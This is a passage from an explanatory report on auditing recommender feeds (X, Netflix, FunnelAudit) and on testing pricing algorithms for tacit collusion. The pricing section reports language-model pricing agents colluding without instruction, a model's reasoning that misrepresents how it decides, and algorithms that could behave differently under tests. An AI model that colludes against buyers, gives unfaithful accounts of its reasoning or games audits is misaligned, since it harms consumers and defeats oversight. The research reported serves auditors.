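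Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason the Meta experiment found no political effect. The experiment only switched the algorithm off. If the algorithm had already led people to follow certain accounts, they would keep seeing posts from those accounts in a chronological feed.

The researchers could test this on X without the company's help because X let users choose between the two feeds. A polling company recruited active US users in July 2023. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. By the third week of September, 4,965 people had completed the final survey.

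Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative.

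Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. If it had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. The estimated change was 0.02 and not statistically significant, even though this part of the experiment had about three times as many people. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

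The researchers found evidence for their explanation in the accounts that people followed. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Their choices of whom to follow also raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by nine percentage points. Switching the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow such accounts.

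The contrast between the two switches is less certain than either result alone, because it compares different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the findings, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much control they wanted over what they read.

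Participants also knew which feed they were using, and their expectations could have affected their answers. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, researchers told participants only that they might or might not notice a difference in their feed. Researchers couldn't do this on X because people had to select the feed themselves. The X study also relied mainly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the feed, and 85% said they had always or mostly done so.

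Independence protects researchers from a company's influence over their work, but X could still have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them, which is the problem that Bagchi and colleagues raised. Because the experiment switched the whole algorithm on or off, the researchers also can't attribute the shift in opinion to any particular weight or objective.

Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds without the company's help. The extension raised or lowered posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. People felt colder towards the other party when the extension raised these posts and warmer when it lowered them. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an outside expert put the change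 at two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a shift that would normally take about three years. This is direct evidence that hostile posts affect their readers, but to connect that effect to a design choice, an auditor would also have to show what led X to rank such posts highly.

### From "ragebait" to the reply predictor

In one case, researchers and a former executive at X provided much of that connection. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 active American users in September and October 2024. Participants completed a standard questionnaire on 19 values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds. The researchers scored the posts for the same values and compared the scores with each person's answers.

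Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, while posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the conflict appeared mainly in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports more broadly that people were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. The finding about replies is more useful to an auditor because replying is one of the actions that X's model predicts.

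A rare action can have a large influence if the ranking score gives it a high weight. Suppose 68 of 1,000 interactions are replies and the rest are likes. With the weights X published in August 2026 (5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like), replies would account for about 42% of the weighted total. X may have used different weights in 2024, and the score uses predicted actions, not past ones, so this calculation only shows that the proposed explanation is plausible.

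Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to an infuriating post to object, and the system treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. They found a stronger pattern among Democrats, but their study was observational and did not vary how often people replied.

The kinds of posts X promoted could also explain some of the same facts. In an article carried by Stuff, a technology site, the researchers write that X was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. If X promoted such posts to everyone, people who cared less about tradition would see more that conflicted with their values, whether or not they replied to anything. Morosini and colleagues' accounts ran only weeks later and never posted a reply, yet For You showed the left-leaning ones far more toxic posts than Following did. This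 suggests that left-leaning users did not see unpleasant posts only because of their own angry replies, although toxicity is different from a conflict of values and X might have counted opening the replies as engagement.

In August 2026 Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded to the study. According to 404 Media, he confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said that it no longer did. He said that the "reply predictor", the part of the model that estimates whether a user will reply, had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract reactions. The company had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. He said that in July X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

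Bier named a component, said that people at X knew of the problem, and described what they did about it. The outside researchers couldn't obtain this information. He was in a position to know and was admitting a fault in a product he had managed, but he also had a reason to present the problem as solved. His statement makes the reply predictor the best-supported explanation, though it doesn't establish how much the predictor contributed to the pattern in the 2024 data.

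X's published code supports part of Bier's account. The August version raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for posts between people who follow each other, which is a fourfold increase, not a fifteenfold one. Bier may have meant that X added 15 to the weight, or he may have meant a different setting. His claim that the algorithm no longer favours replies also seems inconsistent with the code, which still gives a reply ten times the weight of a like in other cases.

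An invented example shows how the change could reduce ragebait without lowering any angry post's score. Suppose the model gives a stranger's infuriating post a 0.06 chance of a reply and a 0.01 chance of a like, and a friend's holiday photo a 0.02 chance of a reply and a 0.10 chance of a like. Ignoring X's other adjustments, the stranger's post scores 0.305 and the friend's photo 0.15. Raising the reply weight to 20 for the friend raises the photo's score to 0.45, which puts it above the stranger's post. A user with few friends on X would have fewer such posts to rank above the angry ones, so the benefit might vary a lot between people.

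Nobody outside X has checked the claimed tenfold reduction. 404 Media's report of his statement includes no test result, definition of ragebait or before-and-after figures. Researchers could collect feeds again and compare them with the 2024 data, but X has made many other changes since then and its users may have changed too. A randomised test in which some users kept the old reply weight would be much better evidence. If X ran one in July, its results would show whether the change worked overall and for users with few friends on the platform.

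## Auditing from inside with experiments and replays

X could run the missing test of its reply weight without recruiting anyone. People with access to a running system can also use old logs to estimate the effect of a change, or rerun a recorded request with part of the system switched off.

### Changing one weight for randomly chosen users

Suppose the video app gives predicted viewing time a weight of 10, and an auditor suspects that this leads the app to show teenagers too many distressing videos. The company could give a random half of its teenage users a weight of 5 and change nothing else. If distressing videos then make up 6% of what that half sees and 8% of what the other half sees, the higher weight adds about two percentage points. (The figures in this and the other worked examples below are invented.) Because the groups differ at the start only by chance, the auditor doesn't have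 to work out which teenagers were already looking for such videos.

Rare outcomes need very large tests. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people, where *d* is the difference to detect and *p* is the average of the two rates. If 10 in every 10,000 teenagers get a run of twelve distressing videos each month under the current weight, and 8 would under the lower one, each group needs about 360,000 people. A large platform could manage that, but outside researchers who recruit a few thousand participants could not.

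The result holds only while the rest of the system stays the same. If the app's filter already removes nearly all distressing videos, the weight will look harmless, but it could become harmful if the filter got worse. It would also be hard to justify raising the weight for randomly chosen teenagers, so tests like this will mostly compare the current setting with safer ones.

### Short tests, connected users and missing outcomes

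*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation methods at Netflix and lists measuring results over too short a period among the industry's common mistakes. Suppose a change makes people watch 3% more each week but raises the share who leave the app each week from 0.5% to 0.7%. After two weeks, total weekly viewing is still about 2.6% higher in the group with the change, so a company that stopped its test then would launch it. The groups draw level after about 15 weeks, and after a year the group with the change watches about 7% less.

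One remedy is a *holdout*, a random group of users whom the company keeps on an older version for months or years. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a control group out of it (*Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The experiment ran for several years and involved nearly two million users, according to *Auditing the audits* (2024). In six of the seven countries studied, Twitter's researchers found that mainstream right-wing politics got a bigger boost from the algorithm than left-wing politics did, according to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). A holdout like this gives strong evidence about the algorithm as a whole but, like the experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off, it can't show which part was responsible.

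Tests can also mislead when users affect one another. *Auditing the audits* points out that Twitter's recommender could influence a retweet twice, first by showing the tweet to a friend and then by deciding whether to show the friend's retweet to the user. Suppose hostile posts make up 6% of every feed, and a new reply weight would reduce this to 4% if everyone had it. One point of the fall would come from reordering each person's own feed, and the other from friends writing fewer hostile posts. In a test on half the users, everyone has some friends with the new weight, so the share falls to 5.5% in the group with the old weight and 4.5% in the group with the new one. The test finds a one-point effect, although a full launch would reduce the share by two points.

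Competition causes the opposite error. If the app boosts half its creators and their average views rise from 100 to 110, the others' average may fall to 90 because viewers have limited time. The boosted creators end up 22% ahead, yet boosting everyone would leave the average at 100. Companies can reduce both problems by randomly assigning whole communities instead of individuals, but they then have far fewer units to compare.

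Finally, a test can't reveal an effect on an outcome that nobody recorded. Engagement logs don't contain users' opinions of each tweet, so Milli and colleagues had to ask users for them. A company could ask a sample of users in each group similar questions. An auditor who reads old test reports should check which outcomes the company measured before accepting that a change did no harm.

### Estimating a change from old logs

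Malmir, Radwan and colleagues at Meta (2026) explain in *Beyond IPS* that companies with large advertising systems can run only a limited number of tests on live users, so they use historical logs to choose which ideas to test. An auditor might use the same logs to study a feed that the company has since replaced.

The standard method is *inverse-propensity estimation*. It requires the old system to have chosen items with some randomness and to have recorded the probability of each choice. The estimated average outcome under a new system is

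(1/*n*) × Σ *r*ᵢ × π_new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *n* is the number of logged events, *r*ᵢ is the outcome of event *i*, *a*ᵢ is the item shown and *x*ᵢ is what the system knew about the user. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old systems would show that item. An event counts for more if the new system would have chosen the item more often.

Suppose the video app has only two videos and asks viewers whether they were glad they watched.

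| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the old system | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Times shown in 1,000 requests | 800 | 200 |
| Viewers glad they watched | 320 | 160 |
| Probability under the new system | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weight on each event | 0.375 | 3.5 |

Without showing the new feed to anyone, the company estimates the new system's figure at (320 × 0.375 + 160 × 3.5) / 1,000, or 68%, compared with 48% under the old one.

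The method fails if the old system never showed video B, because the data then contain no evidence about B. All 1,000 events would involve A, each with a weight of 0.3, and with 400 glad viewers the estimate would be 12%. It is this low because the formula treats the missing 70% of the new system's choices as failures. A common variant, the *self-normalised* estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *n*. It gives 40%, which would be right only if people liked B as much as A.

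Showing B very rarely is not much better. If the old system showed B once in 1,000 requests, that event would have a weight of 700. The estimate would be about 82% if the viewer was glad and 12% if not.

Many companies don't have the probabilities. Malmir and colleagues explain that auctions, filters, caching and business rules all affect which advert a user sees, and that the logs don't record how likely each outcome was. The researchers instead use a replay, which runs recorded requests through the system again after a specified change. Each candidate system picks an advert for every recorded request, and a separate model, trained on the logs, predicts whether the user would have clicked.

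This model is least reliable for adverts that the old system seldom chose. To improve it, the researchers give more weight in training to logged adverts that resemble the candidates' choices. They can also correct the final estimate using the model's errors on real logged clicks. In simulations where the old and new systems overlapped least, the extra weighting raised the share of trials that identified the best candidate from 67% to 81%, and adding the correction raised it to 90%.

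Results on real traffic were more modest. Meta knew the true click rates of five candidate ranking systems from a live test. Picking one at random would find the best 20% of the time. Across 50 random samples of the data, the weighted model found it 40% of the time, or 44% with the correction, while inverse-propensity estimation with estimated probabilities found it 24% of the time. The top two candidates were so close that their estimated order reversed in 24 of the 50 samples, and the researchers concluded that only a live test could separate them.

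They recommend measuring how much of a candidate's output falls where the logs contain little evidence, and running a live test if that share is large. More logs from the same system would not remove this source of error. This is a serious limit for an auditor, because a feed trained to satisfy users might choose very different videos from one trained to maximise viewing time, and the more the choices differ, the less the old logs may show about the alternative.

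### Netflix's measure of what an item adds

Netflix addresses the problem of missing probabilities by deliberately adding some randomness. A module called Exploration & Exploitation sometimes selects an option other than the apparent best one and logs the probability of each selection. Guo and colleagues use these logs to separate an item's quality from the recommender's treatment of it, since a good film can have a low click rate just because a new model places it badly.

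Their first set of measures uses the self-normalised estimate to correct for uneven exposure. Another compares an item with a random item in the same position, so that being at the top of the page doesn't count in a film's favour. The same approach can compare two algorithms.

The most useful measure for an audit is *incrementality*, the value Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender replaced it with its next choice. For a simple recommender, the estimate uses logged occasions when the module happened to show what a system without that item would have shown. This is normally the recommender's first choice, or its second if the first was the removed item.

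In a system with several stages, removing an item changes everything downstream, so Netflix splits the calculation into

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality.

Irreplaceability is the extra value an item brings when it is eligible to appear, and universality is the share of sessions in which it is eligible. Suppose a documentary adds 10 minutes of viewing but is eligible in only 1% of sessions, while a sitcom adds half a minute and is eligible in 40%. Multiplying the two quantities gives the documentary an incrementality of 0.1 minutes per session and the sitcom 0.2. The sitcom contributes more overall, but the documentary is much harder to replace for the people who might see it.

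Guo and colleagues report that recommender teams across Netflix have widely adopted the framework. In one deployment, the staff who arrange titles into rows on the homepage use it to judge which rows are worth having. Netflix checked the estimates against 11 live tests in which it removed rows and measured how much engagement fell. The estimates accounted for roughly 82% of the variation between tests (R² = 0.82).

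That is a good result, but it comes from only 11 tests, and a high R² doesn't rule out estimates that are consistently too large or too small. The team also tried several estimators before choosing one. If it compared them on the same 11 tests, the fit may be worse on new tests.

In another deployment, Netflix monitors these measures over time. One title's score suddenly dropped while the scores of similar titles stayed fairly stable. The drop identified the affected title but not the cause. Developers investigated and found that the title's positive labels had been misattributed in the model's training data.

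The video app could use incrementality to estimate how much distress it would prevent by removing one video. If the recommender's next choice were equally distressing, the estimate would be close to zero, and the company would need to change the recommender instead. Incrementality doesn't show what to change, because it varies the item and keeps the objective fixed.

### Why Mary Poppins was missing from the list

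Incrementality is an average over many sessions, but a dispute may concern a single recommendation. FunnelAudit, a method Li and colleagues published in September 2026, examines why one item did or didn't appear in one user's list.

The audit starts with a contract that specifies the request, the disputed item, the length of the list and whether the item appeared. The contract also lists the *controls* that auditors may test, such as retrieval routes, and names an owner for each. For every control, it records the one permitted change, such as switching a route off, and the stage of the system that the change affects first.

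The software then replays the request under every permitted combination of changes. It keeps the trained models fixed but recalculates every stage that a change could affect. For example, switching off one route alters the merged list of candidates, and so alters what the final ranking model receives. An audit that reused the old merged list would describe a situation the real system could never produce.

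Next, the software searches for the smallest set of other changes that leaves the outcome unchanged but makes it depend on the control being examined. This set is the *contingency*, and its size determines the control's degree of responsibility. Finally, FunnelAudit issues a certificate with the contingency and the results of two complete runs, one just before the control changes and one just after. Another person can rerun both to check the finding. If no contingency exists, the certificate cites the full table of outcomes as proof.

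Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a user of MovieLens, a film-rating service, whose top ten did not include *Mary Poppins*. Nine routes each suggested up to 200 films. A merging step gave each film points for its place on each route's list and kept the 200 highest-scoring films. A ranking model then put these in order. Seven routes suggested *Mary Poppins*, but the ranking model placed it 15th.

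The route SimpleX-I2I had not suggested *Mary Poppins*, but it had been giving points to competing films. Switching off either SimpleX-I2I alone or three other routes together left *Mary Poppins* out of the top ten. With all four off, the film entered the merged list and the ranking model put it sixth. The contingency for SimpleX-I2I consists of switching off the three other routes, so its degree of responsibility is 1/4.

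The researchers applied the method to 258,809 cases from MovieLens and two sets of shopping data, using three ways of combining the routes. Between 4.24% and 16.24% of cases had at least one responsible control. Items that appeared in the list always had one, because switching off every route empties the list. Only 2.44–10.20% of items that didn't appear had one, partly because removing routes rarely adds a missing item to the list.

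Removing one control at a time found only 0.36–7.45% of the responsible pairs of one case and one control. Part of this shortfall follows from the definition of responsibility, which also counts controls that become decisive only after other changes. Most of the missed controls require several such changes. One-at-a-time removal finds exactly the cases in which a single change would have altered the outcome, and these are the most useful to an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat.

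The rule a system uses to combine its routes also affects which routes are responsible for an outcome. Changing the rule made an item appear or disappear in at most 2.39% of cases. But among items absent under both rules, 21–54% of the routes found responsible under either rule were responsible under only one. An auditor who replays a request with the wrong combination rule could therefore reproduce the correct list but misidentify the route responsible for an item's absence.

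A separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes the researchers checked, so the calculations appear sound. Their relevance to commercial feeds is less certain, because the experiments used public datasets and systems the researchers had rebuilt, with only nine or ten on/off controls. Testing every combination of ten controls already takes 1,024 runs per request, although testing 128 random combinations for each pair found about 71–94% of the responsible ones. The researchers also took the ranking model and its objective as given, and a certificate can't establish what anyone intended or whether they are legally liable.

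### Rebuilding a feed from published code or donated data

Missing parts may limit outsiders who try to run similar replays with the code that Twitter and later X released. Bekavac and Mayer studied the version X published in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished feed and worked backwards through each decision, checking that the current system could still reach each piece of code. They found 13 places where the running code depends on something not included in the release.

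The missing parts include the model that predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code contains 30 ranking weights, but all default to zero, so a replay with those defaults would give every post the same score. X published real weights in 2026 in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse, but X still withheld the live model's trained values.

An auditor can still use the code to decide what to ask for. In 2023, if an author had a paid blue checkmark, Twitter multiplied their posts' scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code drops these boosts but passes the author's verification status to the prediction model, which might raise or lower the score. Someone inside X could find out by scoring the same posts twice, changing only the verification status. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that researchers request these results.

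Old code can also mislead auditors. The release includes 36 references to settings that are no longer defined, all in files that the current feed doesn't use. If the researchers hadn't checked for this, they would have reported findings about mechanisms that X no longer runs. Language models also make replays harder, because Grok might label the same post differently on a second run. A faithful replay would need the labels that X saved at the time.

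Auditors can also build a substitute for the missing model. *Auditing the audits* used a browser extension installed by volunteers to collect data on more than 16.7 million tweet views, 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets. It trained models to predict likes and retweets, then simulated feeds for 6,363 accounts interested in French politics over 15 days in March 2023. One version of the feed ranked tweets by the predicted chance of a like plus that of a retweet, and the other put the newest first.

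The simulation suggests a different reading of Twitter's own holdout study. When the researchers separated users by political leaning, they found that engagement ranking favoured politicians whose views matched the user's, even though it can appear to favour right-wing politicians when averaged over all users. *Skewed perspectives* (Bouchaud, 2024) likewise found, with models trained on behavioural data, that maximising engagement promotes posts similar to those a user has already engaged with and plays down other perspectives.

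These studies do test an objective, because the researchers chose engagement as the goal and could observe the results. However, the objective was theirs, not Twitter's. The simulated users also never changed in response to what they saw, and the simulation left out the recommender's influence on what friends chose to retweet. The results are reasonable evidence about what engagement ranking tends to do, but they can't explain any real person's feed.

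### Comparing feeds for users who differ in one respect

If a rule concerns only how a feed treats different people, a regulator may not need to know why the feed behaves as it does. Cen and Shah (2020) designed a test for such rules in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*. The auditor gives the algorithm two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a user's sexual orientation, and checks whether the resulting feeds differ by more than chance would explain. The users can be imaginary, so the auditor needs no personal data, but the company has to let the auditor run the algorithm on chosen inputs.

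The auditor first summarises each feed with one or more estimated numbers, θ̃ and θ̃′. The platform fails if

(θ̃ − θ̃′)ᵀ *I*(θ̃) (θ̃ − θ̃′) ≥ (2/*m*) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε).

*m* is the number of items in each feed, *r* is the number of values that summarise a feed, and ε is the false-positive rate the auditor will accept. *I* is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely those values can be estimated from a feed, and χ² is a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution.

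The formula is simpler if the auditor measures only the share of distressing videos. With shares *p* and *p*′ and a false-positive rate of 5%, the platform fails if

(*p* − *p*′)² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) ≥ 7.68/*m*.

For feeds of 100 videos, the cut-off is 0.077. If one imaginary teenager gets 10% distressing videos and the other gets 20%, the left side is 0.111 and the platform fails. If the auditor entered the two feeds in the opposite order, the left side would be 0.063 and the platform would pass. Cen and Shah acknowledge this asymmetry and suggest testing in both directions or using the midpoint of the two estimates. With the midpoint, the left side is 0.078 and the platform narrowly fails.

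Cen and Shah prove that the false-positive rate approaches the chosen limit as feeds get longer, under assumptions that include independence between items. The guarantee covers one pair of inputs at a time. If an auditor tested 100 independent pairs, with a 5% false-positive rate for each, and failed the platform if any test found a difference, a fully compliant platform would fail more than 99% of the time. Cen and Shah instead let the auditor set an acceptable share of failed tests.

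By design, the test does not specify the platform's objective, and it measures difference rather than harm. Two feeds with 45% and 55% distressing videos would pass at this length, although the gap is the same ten points as before, because a given gap is harder to distinguish from chance when feeds are more varied. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to show people a wider range of content. That incentive makes sense for political news but would be a poor outcome for self-harm videos.

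*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (Huleihel and Refael, 2024) raises other objections. The test treats feeds as independent over time, so a platform could comply during testing and not at other times. It also judges the algorithm by its effect on a hypothetical "most gullible" user, which might cause too many false alarms. The paper proposes following feeds over time and averaging the effect across users. One version of its test compares each feed with a reference feed that ignores the platform's financial interests. The platform would have to supply both feeds, and someone would still have to decide what the reference feed should contain.

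### Testing the objective itself

These methods differ in whether they vary the objective or some other part of the system.

| Method | What changes | Does it test the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Live test of one weight | The balance between predicted actions | Only in part |
| Holdout on an older feed | Everything that differs between the versions | Not separately |
| Estimation from logs | The system that chooses items | Yes, if the logs cover the choices that another objective would make |
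| Netflix's incrementality | One item | No |
| FunnelAudit's experiments | Retrieval routes and, in one version, the rule for sharing space between them | No |
| Rebuilt engagement model | The rule for ordering posts | Yes, but only in a simulation |
| Cen–Shah test | Details about the user | No |

Li and colleagues note that a FunnelAudit contract could include the ranking model if the people commissioning the audit specified an alternative. If that alternative were a model trained for a different goal, the replay would show whether the objective put a particular video in the list.

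The most direct test is to retrain several models to optimise viewing time and several to optimise survey answers, as in the earlier example, and give them to randomly chosen users. The company should also vary the main safeguards, because the safeguards' effects may depend on the objective.

For example, suppose distressing videos make up 8% of the feed when the system optimises viewing time and 4% when it optimises survey answers. With a stricter filter, the shares are 3% and 2.5%. Changing the objective lowers the share by four percentage points with the current filter but only half a point with the stricter one. A company that ran the test only with the stricter filter might conclude that its objective hardly mattered.

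Even this experiment would miss how creators would respond to a different objective. Everyone in it would still be choosing from videos made for an app that rewards viewing time, because creators would have little reason to make anything different until the company changed the objective for most of its users.

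## Testing pricing algorithms for collusion and overcharging

A pricing algorithm learns partly from how competitors change their prices in response to its own. Two sellers can each tell an algorithm to maximise profit, never contact each other, and still end up charging more than they would in a competitive market. An auditor therefore can't infer from high prices alone that the sellers agreed to them.

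### How separate algorithms learn to keep prices high

Here, prices are *competitive* when neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. If both charge more than this, both can earn more, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Economists call an arrangement that removes this temptation *collusion*, and it typically works by punishing whoever cuts the price. Collusion is *tacit* when the sellers sustain it without communicating.

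In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) were the first to show clearly that algorithms can learn collusive strategies by themselves. They simulated sellers that used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm keeps a table with a score, Q, for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. In the main experiment, a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations, so each table has 3,375 scores.

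After each round, the algorithm updates one score:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. The researchers' main example used an α of 0.15 and a δ of 0.95. With those values, an old score of 5, a profit of 0.3 and a best score of 5.2 in the next situation would give a new score of about 5.04. The algorithm chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest score. A high price can get a good score because it leads to a round in which the competitor also charges a high price.

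The researchers measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist that owned all of them. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main example, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

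High profits don't prove collusion, because the algorithms may have failed to find better prices. Earlier simulations had produced high prices even between algorithms with no memory, which couldn't have punished a rival for cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and observed the prices that followed.

In many sessions, both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make and had a competitive price of about 1.47. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The seller forced to cut lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average. Across all sessions, the other seller's punishment made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

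The simulations also show which design choices made this possible. Algorithms with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Algorithms with a memory but a δ of 0.35 had a Δ of 16%, and the coarse list of available prices could account for up to 12 points of that. An engineer might choose a high δ and a memory of past prices for ordinary reasons, without expecting the algorithm to collude.

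### How far the simulations apply to real markets

These algorithms learn very slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per round. But their profits began to rise much earlier, and a company could do some of the training in a simulation before using the algorithm.

The benefit of such training may be limited. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, Δ initially fell to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Coordination is also harder in markets that keep changing. When a seller entered and left at random, Δ fell below 60%, and many price cuts became profitable.

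Other researchers dispute the interpretation. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a detailed re-examination by den Boer and two co-authors, who concluded that the simulations were not sufficient evidence that this kind of algorithm systematically learns to collude. Abada and Lambin showed that outcomes resembling collusion can arise because algorithms explore too little. Buyers pay the high price in either case, but the cause matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, since more exploration might fix the second problem.

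There is also some evidence from real markets. Hartline and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and three co-authors, which found that prices rose substantially after both sellers in a two-seller market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to artificial markets, although a price rise alone isn't enough to show that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

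Language models could remove slow learning as an obstacle to collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learning needs long training and that competitors may be able to exploit it, whereas a language model can set prices in many markets from written instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models sold several products and divided the markets between them without communicating. An auditor who looked only for matching prices could miss this coordination.

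*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found that some kept prices above the competitive level. It also checked whether the models' written reasoning was a reliable guide to their behaviour. The most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its intention to cooperate but misrepresented the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning described that structure most accurately still charged more than the competitive price. An auditor may therefore find useful leads in a model's reasoning but can't use it to rule out collusion.

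*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that studies typically use identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. Real companies use different models, give them private instructions and different information, and update their systems at different times. The experiments so far are good evidence that pricing algorithms can collude without being instructed to, but they can't show how often this happens.

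### Why searching the code for an agreement fails

Calvano and colleagues write that their algorithms "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". An investigator who read the code would find an instruction to maximise one seller's profit and a rule for updating scores. The punishment strategy is spread across thousands of learned numbers, with no explicit reference to an agreement.

Hartline and colleagues explain that US courts have come to require evidence of an express agreement, and that tacit collusion is not illegal by itself. Reviewing code takes expensive expert work and could expose trade secrets.

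They are nearly as sceptical about running the algorithm on test inputs, partly because a company could hide the conditions under which its algorithm colludes, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Calvano and colleagues are more hopeful, because investigators can test an algorithm in a realistic simulation of the market, which they could never do with a human manager.

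An experiment that paired trained pricing algorithms with new partners suggests that a regulator testing for collusion would need trained copies from both companies. Coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair, so an algorithm that colludes with its usual rival could behave competitively when tested against a substitute.

### A test based on prices and sales

Hartline and colleagues propose testing the prices a seller actually charged. The test uses *calibrated regret*, the largest average profit gain the seller could have made from any rule that replaces each price it charged with another:

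calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) × Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

There are *T* rounds, *p*ₜ is the price charged in round *t*, and *u*ₜ is the profit that a given price would have earned in that round. The rule σ assigns each price a replacement, which can be the same price.

In an invented example, a seller's product costs £4 to make, and its algorithm charges either £10 or £8.

| Price charged | Rounds | Sales per round | Profit per round | Profit at the other price |
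|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 60 | 10 | £60 | £72 (18 sales at £8) |
| £8 | 40 | 20 | £80 | £72 (12 sales at £10) |

There are four possible rules. Keeping both prices changes nothing. Always charging £8 gains £12 in each of 60 rounds, an average of £7.20 over all 100. Always charging £10 loses an average of £3.20 per round, and swapping the two prices gains an average of £4. The calibrated regret is the largest of these figures, £7.20 per round. If a price of £8 would have brought only 14 sales in each of the first 60 rounds, the profit per round would have been £56 instead of £72, and the regret would be zero.

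A seller has low regret if it charged close to its most profitable price, given what its competitors charged, and high regret if it kept passing up profit it could have identified from its own data. Sellers who collude have high regret because each could earn more in any one round by undercutting the others.

The regret calculation leaves out any retaliation by competitors that might follow a price cut, so an algorithm that has correctly learned to avoid a price war will still show regret. Hartline and colleagues intend this because they regard pricing that depends on such threats as collusion, but it is the most contestable part of their proposal. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions. The researchers reply that algorithms already exist which achieve low regret whatever competitors do, so a law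 could require every seller to pass the test.

They also explain why the test allows a different replacement for each price. Suppose buyers value each of two products at between £0 and £1, and a seller with costs of 10p can recognise buyers who value both products at 50p or less. It charges those buyers 30p and everyone else 66p, as does its competitor. The seller earns about 17.8p per buyer, slightly more than it would from any single price, so a test that considered only single prices as replacements would find nothing wrong. But it could earn about 19.1p by keeping the 30p price and replacing 66p with 60p.

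### Sales at prices the seller didn't charge

A sales log records what happened at £10 but not what would have happened at £8. The test estimates the missing sales using inverse-propensity estimation, so the seller has to choose its prices partly at random and record the probability of each. If the seller had a 10% chance of charging £8 in a round and made 18 sales when it did, that round counts as 180 sales at £8, and rounds at £10 count as zero.

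This takes a lot of data. Hartline and colleagues prove that the test is reliable if the number of rounds is at least

2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × *p*_max / *r*)² × (1/π_min + 1)²,

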